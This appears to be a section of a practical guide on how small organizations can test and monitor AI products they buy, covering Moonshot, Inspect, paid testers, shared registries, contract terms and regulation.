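Moonshot is free software that runs some of the recommended tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use it. The user selects an application and pastes in an access key, which works like a password between programs. They then choose a set of tests, enter a second key if an AI model will grade the answers, decide how many prompts to run, and click "Run". Moonshot produces a grade from A to E and a file containing every prompt, response and verdict. A non-programmer can do this once someone has installed the software and connected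 it to the application.

The ready-made tests may have little to do with the deployer's work. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the hallucination tests are 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as math and law, and 276 questions about Singapore. A chatbot could score well on these and still give customers a made-up refund policy.

The tests for harmful content are more widely useful, with 100 prompts each on topics such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The sets on medical, legal, financial and election advice have only 25 prompts each, so a system that passes every prompt in a set could still have a failure rate of up to about 11%. These sets also check whether the system gives advice without a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct.

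Moonshot users can add their own test cases, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Connecting Moonshot to an organization's own application is harder because it requires a small piece of custom code, according to AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify moonshot*. The housing office could therefore write the letters and the right answers itself, but would need a programmer for perhaps a day to connect its system.

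### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free toolkit developed with the company Meridian Labs, is more flexible but takes more technical skill. Users install it with the programming language Python and start tests by typing commands. Each test has three parts:

- The dataset is a table with an input and the right answer in each row. Inspect can read one saved from a spreadsheet as a CSV file.
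- The solver gets an answer for each input. The simplest solver sends the input straight to a model.
- The scorer compares the answers with the right ones, either by matching text or by asking a model to grade them.

The housing office could put 300 letters in one column of a table and label each "urgent" or "routine" in the next. A programmer would write a short script to load the table, run the test and compare the answers with the labels. They would also have to replace the simplest solver with one that contacts the vendor's product, because otherwise the office would be testing only the model inside that product.

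After the run, caseworkers can read each exchange in a web browser. Inspect's ready-made grader uses the model under test by default, so if a model grades the answers, the office should choose a different one.

Inspect can also test agents in an isolated environment and limit their messages, time and spending. Its more than 200 ready-made tests are mostly general benchmarks, and few are likely to resemble a small organization's work.

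A non-programmer might ask an AI coding agent to write the script, and Inspect's documentation includes a version for this purpose. A mistake in the script could make every letter pass. The office can check for this by deliberately putting wrong answers in five rows of the table. If the program still scores 100%, something is broken.

### Paid testers

Specialist firms can build connections to a system, generate attacks and read technical logs, which many small organizations can't do. The Singapore pilot showed that such firms could design tests for very different products, usually without taking much of the deployer's time. But the testing market is young. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for official accreditation of testing firms and for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval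 complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organizations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

The testing firm Resaro describes a test for Singapore Airlines in *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* and argues that outside testers can find an organization's blind spots and build users' trust. That is plausible, though Resaro has an interest in promoting its services, and a buyer who can't judge an AI product may also struggle to judge a tester. To check the tester, the buyer could withhold a few failures that its own staff have found and see whether the tester finds them. It should also ask for every output so that its own experts can recheck a sample.

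### Registries and shared studies

Organizations that use similar products can also pool their results. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI for 12 uses of AI in medical imaging, such as detecting bleeding in the skull or blood clots in the lungs. The hospital removes identifying details from each radiologist's report, and a language model then extracts the finding. The registry measures how often the imaging AI's output agrees with the report. A hospital can compare its rate with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose, and investigate the cases where its AI and radiologists disagree.

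If a hospital's radiologists disagree with the AI twice as often as those at other hospitals, the hospital has good reason to look for a distribution shift, and it doesn't need a statistician to see this. But the registry can't detect errors that the radiologist also made. If a radiologist sees the AI's result first and accepts a mistake, the registry records it as agreement.

Hospitals can also share results without sharing patients' records. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues ran a computer-based feasibility study of monitoring radiology AI across hospitals. Their system tracked the quality of incoming data, the pattern of the AI's results, and its agreement with radiologists. They concluded that it could give early warnings, but a feasibility study can't show how many faults it would catch in practice.

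Small hospitals may need outside help to monitor their AI. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, recommends regional networks to support them. Ten participants in the study were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

Schwartz and Waters proposed FRAME, a project based at Virginia State University, in March 2026. Instead of starting with what happens at each site, as registries do, it would have large panels of people work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report where they got confused, corrected the output or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks without people, and the gap between the two sets of results would show how much depends on the user. Bean and colleagues found such a gap with medical chatbots, but they needed a large study to measure it for three models.

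FRAME would regularly publish figures on things like rework, success in different languages, and the effort people spend checking output. Sponsors would help design the tasks, and organizations could use the results without exposing their own data.

FRAME is still only a plan. Even if it works, its panelists won't be the housing office's tenants, and the researchers would use safe substitutes for high-stakes tasks. The results could help the office choose a product and decide what to test, but the office would still need to run its own trial.

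### Central or local testing

The best argument for central testing is that one small organization can't check enough cases to detect rare failures reliably. If the letter-sorting program fails on one letter in a thousand, an office that reads 150 letters has a 14% chance of seeing a failure. If twenty offices each read 150 letters, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will see a failure. Pooling results works only if the offices use the same version, notice the failures and tell each other.

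A central laboratory could also afford specialists, and would be under less pressure to approve a product a manager had already chosen. Schwartz and Waters say that shared testing would spare each organization the cost of building its own system. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, agree that good evaluation needs its own infrastructure. Both pairs are promoting their own testing projects.

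The best argument for local testing is that some failures occur only at a particular site. For example, a sepsis alert threshold that suits other hospitals may be wrong for the one using it. A laboratory also can't test whether a particular ward's nurses will notice an error. Outside approval may also discourage local checks, as Ontario's approval of AI scribes probably did.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Chowdhury and Kumar also want individual products tested in their actual workflows, and the American College of Radiology recommends local testing before launch and using its registry afterward. A laboratory could sensibly test what is the same everywhere, such as security and how often a product invents facts in standard documents, while each deployer tests the product with its own data, settings and staff. A deployer that can afford only one kind of testing should run a small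 local trial and look for published results on the rest.

### What contracts and laws can require

A contract can prevent a deployer from testing at all. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI product under a license banning any "test or review" of it. The school, which had experts in AI governance and an AI committee, got the ban removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been only standard wording that other buyers could get removed too.

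Before signing, a deployer should ask for:

- permission to test the product, hire an outside tester and share the results with other customers
- a test copy with the live settings, and traces that staff can read
- 30 days' notice of significant changes, with the old version available until the notice period ends
- test results for each main type of case
- a deadline for answering reports of serious errors, and the right to leave if the vendor doesn't fix them

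The 30 days is a suggestion, and an office that tests slowly may need longer. A small office may not have enough bargaining power to get all of this alone, but it could buy jointly with other offices or through a public purchasing agency.

US federal agencies have stronger rights. Ho and colleagues, writing in early 2026, explain that White House budget office rules require agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it. The term broadly covers AI behind decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the likely effects, have an independent reviewer within the agency check that assessment, and monitor the system after launch. Their contracts must allow them to do this. The rules don't bind private hospitals, companies or local schools, but a vendor that accepts testing by a federal agency will find it harder to justify refusing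 the same to a school.

The EU AI Act also imposes duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they find a serious risk, they must stop using the system and report the risk. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on people's rights before first use. Neither article requires deployers to test accuracy locally before launch.

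The Act's rules for high-risk systems could help with a trial because they require developers to build in logging and state how accurate the system is, including, where appropriate, for particular groups of people. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and decisions about public benefits, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. Until then, buyers who want logging and accuracy figures need to put them in the contract.

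A nonbinding report by Rao and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2026, divides the monitoring of AI in use into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. A deployer could use these as a checklist. The report mainly documents problems, including a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, so a small organization can't yet solve its monitoring problem by asking a vendor to meet one. One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

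### Which aids are worth most to a small organization

No study has compared these aids, so this ranking is a judgment. It is meant for an organization with a few dozen staff and no AI specialist that uses a finished product from a vendor.

1. **Permission to test the product with its live settings.** Without this, the organization can't check anything else for itself.
2. **Notice of updates, with time to retest.** It costs the buyer little and stops a good result from becoming worthless overnight.
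3. **Readable traces.** They show what to fix and can reveal actions that the output hides.
4. **One address for reporting errors.** The organization can set this up in a day without the vendor's help, but it will hear about only some of the failures.
5. **Test results for each type of case.** They help staff choose what to test, even though the vendor produced them.
6. **Pooled testing with similar organizations.** This could rank higher where a registry already exists, as in radiology.
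7. **A paid tester.** The cost is hard to justify for a tool that drafts summaries.
8. **Moonshot or Inspect.** Either can save time on large or repeated tests if a programmer is available, but staff can enter 300 cases by hand.
9. **FRAME.** It may help buyers choose products once it has published results.

A paid tester is a high priority for an agent that can move money or delete records, because a mistake in setting up the trial could itself do damage.
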